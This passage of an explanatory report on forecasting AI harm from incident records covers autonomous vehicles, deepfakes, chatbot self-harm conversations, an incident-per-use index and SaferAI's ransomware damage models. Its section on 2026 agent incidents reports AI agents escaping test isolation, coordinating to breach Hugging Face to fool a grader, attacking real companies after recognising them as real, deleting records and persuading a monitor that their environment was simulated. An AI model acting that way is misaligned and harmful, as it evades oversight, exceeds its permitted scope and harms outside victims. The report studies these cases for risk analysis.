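The news-based and mandatory records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months. Some agreement would occur by luck, so the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

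A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Here, the observed agreement was 15.3% and chance alone would have produced 9.7%, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062. The phase in news reports was almost useless for predicting the phase in mandatory reports.

This is strong evidence against reading monthly news-based counts as a measure of risk, but the method limited how closely the two series could agree. The news-based series had no incidents in 54% of months, and the DMV series never received the "no evidence" phase, so those months could not match. Even if every other month had matched, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.4. The news-based series also covers incidents that the DMV series does not, including those outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months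 from January 2019 to February 2025, but that span contains only 74, so at least one of those figures is wrong.

The suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company, shows the difference between the sources more directly. Cruise had been filing six to eight collision reports a month with the DMV, but filed almost none after it stopped operating in October 2023. The news-based measure of risk rose slightly over the next six months because the suspension attracted coverage. A forecaster using only that measure might have concluded that taking the cars off the road had increased the risk.

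The choice of date can reverse a trend. When Abraham and colleagues dated autonomous-vehicle incidents by when they happened, recorded incidents rose by 44% about every three years in one model. When they used the dates of the news reports instead, the trend was downward. Reports appeared an average of 170 days after the incident, and news outlets can keep publishing articles about a famous crash for years.

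Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can still learn from such a database. They read the entries and identified Waymo's early tests in California, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023 as the main changes in how much risk the public faced. That is a reasonable use of the records, but the researchers already knew the industry's history. No one has tested whether an independent panel could identify such changes for a less familiar technology.

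### Incidents per mile

Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 autonomous-vehicle incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. With only 39 events, the 95% interval from chance variation alone is about 1.2 to 2.3, and unreported incidents add further uncertainty.

The monthly number of incidents was roughly flat over those four years, while the rate per million miles fell by an average of 0.023 each month, or about 1.1 over the period. Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents is explained by more driving, not greater danger per mile. But the fall in the rate was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate had no trend, random variation would still produce a slope at least this steep, up or down, about 27% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the four-year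 change, calculated from the p-value, runs from a fall of about 3 incidents per million miles to a rise of about 1.

The numerator is also weak. The 39 incidents come from the news-based database, which performed badly against the DMV's records, and some happened outside California, while the mileage covers only California. The 793 mandatory collision reports the researchers had would have been a better basis for a rate per mile. The calculation therefore shows why a denominator matters but cannot establish that autonomous vehicles became safer.

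### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody records how much people use deepfake tools, which use AI to make realistic fake images, video or audio of people. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025 and used stars on GitHub as a substitute measure. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and users can "star" a project they like or want to find again. The researchers counted stars for eight leading deepfake projects and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, because old tools fall out of use.

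They then fitted a model that predicts each month's incidents from this measure of exposure, the number of Google searches for "deepfake", and time. They measured excess risk as the difference between the actual and predicted numbers on a logarithmic scale. An algorithm divided this measure into periods with different average levels, with a penalty for each extra division. The main result was a lasting rise in excess risk in March 2022. Recorded incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before then and 6.5 a month afterwards, although the raw numbers did not surge until 2023.

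The month of the break depends on the method:

| Analysis | Start of the higher level |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | March 2022 |
| Stars lose half their weight in 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Separate check with the main analysis's 24 months | September 2021 |
| Lower penalty, which allows more divisions | January 2023, after a rise in October 2021 that only restored the level from before July 2020 |

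Every version shows a shift to a higher level, so the increase is much better supported than its date. The separate check casts particular doubt on the date because it puts the break six months earlier than the main analysis does, despite using the same 24-month setting and penalty.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but give no release date for either. Both programs appear to have been released in mid-2023 or later, which is after every date in the table. If so, they cannot have caused the break, though they may have contributed to later incidents. Forecasters should be wary of this kind of explanation, because the field has new releases every month and it is easy to find one near any change in a graph.

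GitHub stars are also a weak measure of use, because a programmer can star a project without running it, and someone who makes a fake image with a commercial app may never visit GitHub. From February to September 2025, recorded incidents reached 13.2 a month, their highest level in the data, but excess risk returned almost to its historical average because stars had increased so much. Abraham and colleagues do not determine whether deepfakes had become less harmful per use or stars had grown faster than use.

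The finding that a TikTok policy introduced in August 2020 sharply reduced deepfake risk has less support than its low p-value suggests. It is based on comparing the three months before the policy with the three months after. The database was then recording about one deepfake incident every four months, so one more or one fewer news story could have changed the result.

Three standard forecasting methods, applied to the same record of deepfake incidents, predicted averages of 2.6, 8.8 and 16.4 incidents a month for the following year. The past counts could not show whether incidents had already peaked, as the lowest forecast assumed, or would continue their recent rise, as the highest assumed.

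### Conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure chatbot use separately from harm. They defined exposure as conversations in which people in the United States sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and counted harm when the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source records these conversations directly, so the researchers combined several sources.

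OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied that percentage to the estimated number of weekly users of all chatbots in the United States, which grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They estimated from OpenAI's published tests that the company's default model gave an undesired response 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

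| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while total harm increased, as in the earlier hypothetical AI-agent example. News-based records could not have revealed the improvement because they showed only a rising number of cases.

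The totals depend on strong assumptions. OpenAI's tests used difficult conversations, so the estimated shares of undesired responses are probably too high for ordinary ones. Other chatbots may perform differently from ChatGPT, especially those that play a character and are popular with teenagers. To allow for such errors, Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate a range and simulated many combinations. Exposure rose while harm per conversation fell in 58.6% of them, both rose in 9.8%, and the direction was unclear in 31.6%.

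The method worked less well for deliberate crime. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trends for cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers do not disclose how many people they target and many failed attacks go unreported. Even a complete list of successful attacks would leave the denominator unknown.

### An index of incidents relative to use

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, attempted a broader measure for frontier AI. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and his co-authors include employees of insurers and of AI developers. Their incident index averages four series:

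- entries about generative or frontier AI in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's disclosures about harmful content
- Anthropic's disclosures about harmful content and banned accounts
- lawsuits involving frontier or generative AI

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Google Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the number of tokens models processed, and business spending on model access. Business spending has double weight because the other series mostly reflect consumer use. The researchers divided each series by its 2023 value before averaging, so that series with larger numbers would not dominate the index.

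By 2025, the incident index had risen 3.77-fold and the usage index 19.26-fold, so incidents relative to use had fallen to 19.6% of their starting level. With one series left out at a time, that percentage ranged from 11.2% to 30.9%. With two left out at a time, incidents relative to use fell in 35 of 36 combinations.

The exception came from removing both the AI Incident Database and lawsuits from the incident index, which left only the companies' disclosures. The index then rose 145.8-fold. Trout and colleagues attribute this to missing data for 2023, which is plausible, but it also means that company disclosures alone cannot support the fall. Evidence for it must come from news reports or lawsuits, which depend heavily on what people choose to report or take to court.

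The true incident rate per use could have stayed level only if the chance of an incident entering the index had dropped to about a fifth of its 2023 value. A drop that large would be surprising, but the researchers suspect that in the AI Incident Database, growing underreporting outweighs the effect of greater public attention. If the chance of recording had halved, the corrected ratio would be about 39% instead of 19.6%.

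The only comparison within one company shows a much smaller decline than the overall index, which fell by an average of more than 50% a year. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation reports and actions increased 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT increased 5.8-fold, so the ratio of reports and actions to messages fell by about 12%. Better detection at OpenAI could explain part of the difference, since a company that looks harder finds more violations even if its product is no more dangerous.

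The parts of the index also measure different things. A banned account may represent harm that a company prevented, while a lawsuit is an allegation that a court may reject. Newer reasoning models process many more tokens for the same request, so token counts can make use seem to grow faster than the number of tasks. The three yearly values are also too few for a formal test of the trend.

The company has a commercial interest in how readers interpret these results. Its report argues that insurers can offer substantial cover for AI agents by 2030 if they cooperate, and evidence of improving reliability makes the risk look more insurable. The report also warns that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, which gives businesses a reason to buy cover. This interest doesn't make either claim wrong, and Trout and colleagues disclose many of the index's defects, but the index deserves less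 weight than a measure from an organisation with no stake in the market.

The index and the self-harm estimate both suggest that use has grown faster than harm. They do not independently confirm each other, because both use OpenAI's data and share an author, Sean McGregor, who developed the AI Incident Database. He is also an author of the autonomous-vehicle study, which describes that database's shortcomings with unusual openness.

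### Why a lower average rate can hide greater severe risk

An incident rate gives a trivial mistake the same weight as a disaster. Suppose a system causes 1,000 incidents per billion uses, each costing $10,000, for a total of $10 million. A later version causes 200 incidents per billion uses. Of these, 199 still cost $10,000 each, but one costs $100 million. The incident rate has fallen by 80%, yet the loss per billion uses has risen about tenfold, to $102 million.

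Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their index does not show how losses are distributed. They describe a progression from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. A few examples cannot establish a trend in severity, although the harm AI systems cause through competence could grow even as their errors become rarer. Trout and colleagues also report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect many customers at once. An incident count made up mostly of separate, minor failures would give little warning of such a widespread failure.

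A lack of severe incidents in the record is also weak evidence. Even if the 362 incidents from 2025 were an independent, representative sample and none was catastrophic, the 95% upper bound on the share that are catastrophic would be about 0.8%, or one in 120. That bound is too high to be reassuring when a single event could kill thousands of people.

Weighting incidents by severity would help if raters judged severity consistently. Abraham and colleagues tried this for autonomous vehicles, using ratings already in the AI Incident Database. The weighted total rose slightly over time while the plain count stayed flat, but the rise was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.078). None of the 75 incidents was rated "severe", the highest level, even though they included a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 and the death of a pedestrian struck by an Uber test car in 2018. The ratings came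 from a scale for national-security impact, so they could not show whether crashes were becoming deadlier.

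## Investigations of the 2026 agent incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and a team of outside researchers reconstructed the attack, largely from the agents' own messages and written reasoning. Incident databases rarely hold this much detail. Forecasters can use this case and several breaches by Anthropic's models to study what capability, exposure, safeguards and vulnerability each contributed.

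### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to break into a program through a specified flaw. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in runs that began on July 7. OpenAI had meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from the other agents. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through an internal software service, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face.

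Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the permitted way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to fool the automated grader, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. The agents expected it to check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI had not set up any such check.

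The agents reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the internal service. They then combined login credentials exposed online with weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production machines and copy four private code repositories. METR judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. A capability score for a single agent would therefore have understated the hazard.

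An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. OpenAI describes the two models as comparable in scale, but it had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate. Comparing how prone the two models were to join the attack would require knowing how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched.

OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses in its products, as AISI did in its capability tests. It later repeated the test with the software and instructions that its customers' agents normally run with. In preliminary experiments, the model's propensity to compromise systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI tested its own safeguards, but even a much smaller reduction would matter to a forecaster because the model's underlying capability was the same in both conditions.

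The human safeguards also failed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May, and some had reached the internet by May 26. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the internal service, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator control of it.

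OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Agents had reached the internet again by the next day, so it would have been a mistake to lower the forecast incident rate because of the repair.

Luck may have limited the damage. Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

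METR's account has its own limits. Its team had six days on OpenAI's premises to review more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

### One episode or 17,000 events

The size of the incident depends on the unit used to measure it. The table's figure for the events that Hugging Face reconstructed comes from Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

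| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Messages and files that agents exchanged | More than 70,000 |
| Recorded events that Hugging Face reconstructed | More than 17,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Hugging Face machines on which agents ran code | 41 |
| Victims | 1, or more if the count includes people whose outside accounts the agents misused |
| Causal episodes | 1 |

Which unit to count depends on the purpose. A security team planning how many alerts it must handle needs the number of actions, and an insurer needs the number of victims. A forecaster estimating the chance of at least one such breach next year needs the number of causal episodes, because the agents did not act independently.

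If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the low end of "tens of thousands", then 3.5% of them joined the attack. Most of these agents joined because others were already involved. Of the 533 that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. A test of 100 agents isolated from each other might therefore have produced no attacks, even though it would have had a 97% chance of producing at least one if each agent had an independent 3.5% chance of attacking.

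Counting the breach as one episode avoids that mistake, but one event is not enough to estimate a rate precisely. The 95% interval for the expected number of such episodes in a comparable period is about 0.03 to 5.6.

The number of separate episodes is debatable. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's internal service. OpenAI treats this as separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Defining an episode by its victim would also give two episodes, while defining it by the underlying weakness could give one.

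### Which breaches shared a cause

The Hugging Face disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the sixth, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application.

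Anthropic later found a fourth incident and a seventh run, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says the same partner built all four tests, and the July account identifies it as Irregular, a security company. Every prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

One test of whether incidents share a cause is whether a single change would have prevented them all. Closing the connection in Irregular's tests would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. It would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, where the agents broke through a barrier, or the one in AISI's July test, where AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI also describes the incidents involving AISI and Irregular as separate from its own.

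Anthropic's four incidents have a common cause, while the OpenAI and AISI cases only resemble them. If another developer that used Irregular's tests had a breach, the shared partner would be a good reason to look for the same open connection, but it would not establish that the connection caused the breach.

In all these cases, the developer or tester had told models to carry out cyberattacks and had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks. Mythos 5 was involved in one of Anthropic's incidents and in most of AISI's affected runs. Analysts can therefore group the same cases by network fault, model or testing practice, and should state which grouping a count uses.

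| | Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Agents found unknown flaws and coordinated an attack | In the three incidents from the July account, basic techniques were enough |
| Exposure | Tens of thousands of agents, some running for days | Seven runs of about 10 to 34 hours of active work |
| Safeguards | Product filters off, and an early alert did not stop the test | Product filters off, with the network settings as the main barrier |
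| Vulnerability | Exposed credentials and flaws in data processing | Weak passwords and automatic installation of untrusted software |

Databases don't distinguish well between incidents, victims and shared faults. The OECD monitor has two entries for the same three breaches: *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated July 30, and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated September 1. Counting entries gives two, counting victims gives three, and counting shared faults gives one.

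Anthropic found the first six runs among 141,006 in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure the chance that Claude attacks a real system when it finds an open connection, because many of the runs may never have given it the opportunity. Estimating that chance requires dividing by the number of runs in which the connection was open.

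### Months between event and disclosure

| Case | Event | Developer's discovery | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September |

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it knew that an autonomous agent was responsible but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the companies attributed the breach to OpenAI models five days later. This was the fastest attribution of the three cases, and Hugging Face had detected the attack itself.

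Anthropic's cases took much longer to discover, and might never have been found if the company had not searched for them. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions. On August 1, three breaches by Claude models were known. A fourth had occurred more than six months earlier, but Anthropic's first scan had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe.

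The descriptions of the incidents changed along with the count. Anthropic's July account of the Opus 4.7 incident covered stolen credentials and access to a database. Its later assessment added that the model had deleted records, so a severity rating based on the July account would also need revising.

Recent months will nearly always look safer than they were, because some breaches become public only later. For example, if a third of breaches become public within a month and almost all within a year, three known breaches from last month would suggest about nine in total. No one has enough cases to estimate what fraction of AI agent breaches become public within a month, and that fraction will change whenever companies search harder for breaches.

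Searches prompted by a disclosure also produce misleading clusters of reported incidents. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to begin a review two days later, which found three incidents the following day. Those incidents had begun as early as April, but a graph of disclosures would make it seem that OpenAI's breach had set them off. Counts by developer are hard to compare because some companies search more thoroughly than others.

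### What the pauses and new controls changed

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on July 20 and halted all training and use of the research model five days later. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported a wider pause on August 18. That month, OpenAI said a significant number of workloads for its Astra models would remain paused until it moved them to more secure systems. Anthropic suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

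A pause lowers exposure only while it lasts. If the work is spread evenly over the year, a two-week halt removes about 4% of the year's exposure, or less if the company catches up afterwards. A yearly forecast depends more on whether the work is safer when it resumes.

Some of the new rules address the failures directly. In June, OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the work if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says outside testers should check the network barrier before every test and confirm that each task has a solution. Prompts should tell a model not to use the internet, rather than assert that it has no access.

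OpenAI calculates that its new monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Anthropic replayed its incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Both companies tested their monitors on incidents they already understood, so the monitors may perform differently on new kinds of incident. Another Anthropic monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated.

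A forecaster can't apply the July rate to 2027 without adjustment. Exposure fell and then partly recovered, the controls probably lowered the chance that a hazardous act would reach an outside system, and closer monitoring made incidents more likely to be discovered. Few reported incidents in the autumn could reflect better safeguards, or suspended tests and undiscovered incidents.

### Capability growth or faulty tests

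Some people think these cases confirm that risk is rising with capability. A researcher who investigated the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. Weaker models could not have found the unknown flaws or kept up such a long operation, which in their view is why barriers that OpenAI had considered adequate stopped working.

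It explains Anthropic's incidents less well. In July, the company reported that its models had used only basic techniques, through a connection that was already open. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to behave as intended). Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented them. The impossible tasks in ExploitGym support the same reading, since they gave OpenAI's agents a reason to look for other ways to succeed.

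Faulty tests do not explain why models continued when they had evidence that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but generally kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic has since dropped its emphasis on operational failure and now also blames biased reasoning and recklessness.

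Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that the internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. But in later reruns from points in the same transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so the original run was a poor guide to how it tends to behave.

The two readings are also more compatible than they seem. Suppose 5% of test environments have a fault that leaves a way out, which an older model uses 1% of the time and a newer one 40% of the time. Over 10,000 tests, the older model causes 5 incidents and the newer one 200. Every incident involves a faulty environment, but the fortyfold rise comes entirely from the change in model. Cutting the share of faulty environments to 0.5% would reduce the newer model's incidents to 20. So even if investigators find a fault in every case, newer models may still be more dangerous than older ones.

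In that example, the model could have become more skilled or more willing, and evidence suggests that training can change willingness alone. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before this training, the same model did not misbehave as much. A capability index would probably not detect this difference.

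Researchers could separate the explanations by running older and newer models through the same two tests, one faulty and one sound, on a network isolated from real systems. If capability drives the risk, more capable models should cause more breaches even when the fault is the same. If the test setup is mainly responsible, breaches should nearly disappear in the sound test for all models.

Anthropic ran a simulated test that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This counts against the idea that each new model is more hazardous per use. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the result may not hold on a real network.

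Company records could supply the missing data. Developers would need to count how often each model had a way to escape and how often it did so, including older models that received no news coverage. The Decoder lists other questions METR wants investigators to answer, such as whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned fixes address its root causes. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents, which could help with both.

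Incidents outside testing would be the most informative evidence on whether faulty tests are the main problem. If they are, breaches should stay rare among customers' agents, which run with filters on and usually aren't told to attack anything. If breaches begin to appear among those agents, and become more frequent per task as models improve, faulty tests will no longer be a sufficient explanation.

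## Models that convert capability scores into expected harm

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model, or a regulator planning for models that do not exist yet, has to estimate harm from test results before any incident has happened. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has built risk models that do this for cyberattacks. They convert an AI system's scores on two benchmarks into an estimate of annual damage in dollars. A separate risk model by the researcher Luca Righetti estimates how a gain in people's laboratory ability would change the annual probability of a bioterrorist epidemic.

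### SaferAI's equation and its six steps

SaferAI began with a smaller study, in which experts related scores on one cybersecurity benchmark, Cybench, to one risk factor. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended the idea to whole attacks, using this equation:

expected annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

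The first three factors give the expected number of successful attacks, and the fourth converts it into money. The equation is more detailed than the three-term formula of Wisakanto and colleagues, because it separates the number of attackers from how often each one tries. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the factors of the equation.
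3. Estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
4. Choose measurable indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be at different levels of those indicators.
6. Combine the estimates into a distribution of annual damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from an amateur tricking a small firm into paying an invoice to the wrong account to a state agency stealing weapons designs. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to give attackers a noticeable advantage. The nine are therefore not a representative sample of cybercrime, so an increase in estimated risk for most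 of them would not show that AI makes most cybercrime worse.

### A ransomware scenario without AI

In the scenario that the researchers document most fully, a group of about ten criminals breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in software reachable from the internet. They copy the company's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

The number of groups comes from a chain of assumptions. The researchers start with 700 ransomware affiliates, criminals who carry out attacks with software that other criminals supply, and assume that about 200 of them are groups of this size. They then assume that 40% of those groups attack companies of the right size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through a software flaw. That leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten. Some of these shares could easily be wrong. One of their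 sources found data theft in 83% of ransomware cases. Replacing the second 40% with that figure would give 19 groups, although some of those cases may not have involved encryption.

The researchers estimated the number of attempts per group per year in three ways. They got 150 from staff time, 350 from records of successful attacks, and 400 by assuming that a group needs about one ransom a month to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving most weight to staff time. The two higher estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed, but the chance in the finished model is 6.4%, which would raise those estimates to about 550 and 625.

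The 6.4% comes from dividing the attack into steps, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. The model treats every included step as necessary, so the probabilities multiply:

P(success) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

Nine of the steps can fail, and the attackers' chance of success at each ranges from 50% to 90%. If AI raised each of the nine probabilities by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, the chance of completing the attack would rise from 6.4% to about 15%.

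A successful attack costs the victim $650,000 in recovery, on the researchers' best estimate. They put the average ransom at $550,000 when a victim pays, and assume that 30% do, which adds $165,000. With the total rounded to $0.8 million, the annual damage is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million

This corresponds to about 128 successful attacks a year, so the chance of at least one is nearly 100%. For a crime this common, forecasting the annual loss is more useful than forecasting the probability of an incident.

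The researchers made one check against outside data. If all of the roughly 3,000 people they assume work as affiliates earned as much as the members of these groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging for the estimate of harm without AI, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds.

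### From a benchmark score to a level of capability

SaferAI examined more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench consists of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. To represent the AI of late 2025, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 55% on Cybench and a score of 12.5% on BountyBench from an OpenAI coding agent running o3.

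An expert would struggle to say what a score of 12.5% means for a ransomware group. The researchers therefore ranked each benchmark's tasks by difficulty and described an AI system by the hardest task it could complete. In making their estimates, experts assumed the system could also complete every easier task.

This conversion is rough. The OpenAI agent solved the BountyBench tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, and those ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the model treats the agent as able to complete the 14 easiest tasks. The agent had solved only two of those 14. It also had three attempts at each task, which makes it look more reliable than it was. On the other hand, the leaderboard did not yet include newer and probably stronger systems.

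Some factors also have little to do with the benchmark assigned to them. Finding real software flaws is clearly relevant to breaking into a company, but the researchers acknowledge that the size of the ransom probably depends little on either benchmark. They used Cybench for ransom size because some of its tasks involve cryptography.

### Collecting and combining the estimates

For the ransomware scenario, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each factor at each of five difficulty levels, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between them. Each expert had to give 50 such sets of estimates for one scenario. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate prediction, and revised their answers. SaferAI estimates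 that the process takes eight weeks and costs $10,000.

That was too expensive to repeat eight times, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the other scenarios. They prompted it to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a network defender, and had one human expert look for implausible values. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario, which allowed the researchers to compare its estimates with those of the nine people.

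The researchers combined the answers using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect quantities and the probability distribution of each quantity depends on the quantities that point to it. In this network, arrows run from the benchmark scores to the factors and from the factors to annual damage, so entering a higher score can change several factors at once.

They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a distribution by making many random draws. For each draw, the computer picks one expert, takes a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. One draw might have 20 groups making 150 attempts each, with a 3% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success, for a total of $90 million. Thousands of draws show how often the total would be below $10 million or above $1 billion if the experts' ranges were right. Taking all the values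 in a draw from the same expert preserves the difference between experts who are pessimistic about everything and those who are not.

The simulation matters because multiplying the most likely values does not give the expected damage. For quantities such as the number of groups, the researchers use a PERT distribution, whose average is

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

The baseline range for the number of groups is 1 to 40, with 10 most likely. If 1 and 40 were the absolute limits, the average would be 13.5. Applying the same shortcut to every factor raises the estimate without AI from $102 million to about $160 million, mainly because the ranges for groups, attempts and costs extend much further above their most likely values than below them.

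### Annual damage at three levels of capability

The table shows the ransomware scenario without AI, with the AI of late 2025, and with a hypothetical system that reliably solves the tasks in both benchmarks. The estimates with AI come from Claude, because Murray and colleagues published the human experts' totals only as charts. Brackets show the 5th to 95th percentile range.

| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated benchmarks |
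|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per success | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Annual damage | $102m | $103m ($8.8m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

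The columns with and without AI contain different statistics, so it is wrong to conclude from them that late-2025 AI adds only $1 million of damage and makes attacks less likely to succeed. The $102 million and the 6.4% are products of most likely values, while the corresponding figures with AI are the peaks of simulated distributions. When several uncertain factors are multiplied, the peak of the result can be far below the product of the individual peaks.

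It is fairer to multiply the most likely value of every factor in all three cases. The chance of success is then 6.4% without AI, 11% with late-2025 AI and 14% with AI that saturates both benchmarks, and annual damage is $102 million, $258 million and $590 million respectively. By Claude's estimates, late-2025 AI makes this crime about two and a half times as damaging, and AI that saturated both benchmarks would make it nearly six times as damaging. Neither figure is an expected value, and some of the difference may arise because Claude did not produce the estimates for the case without AI.

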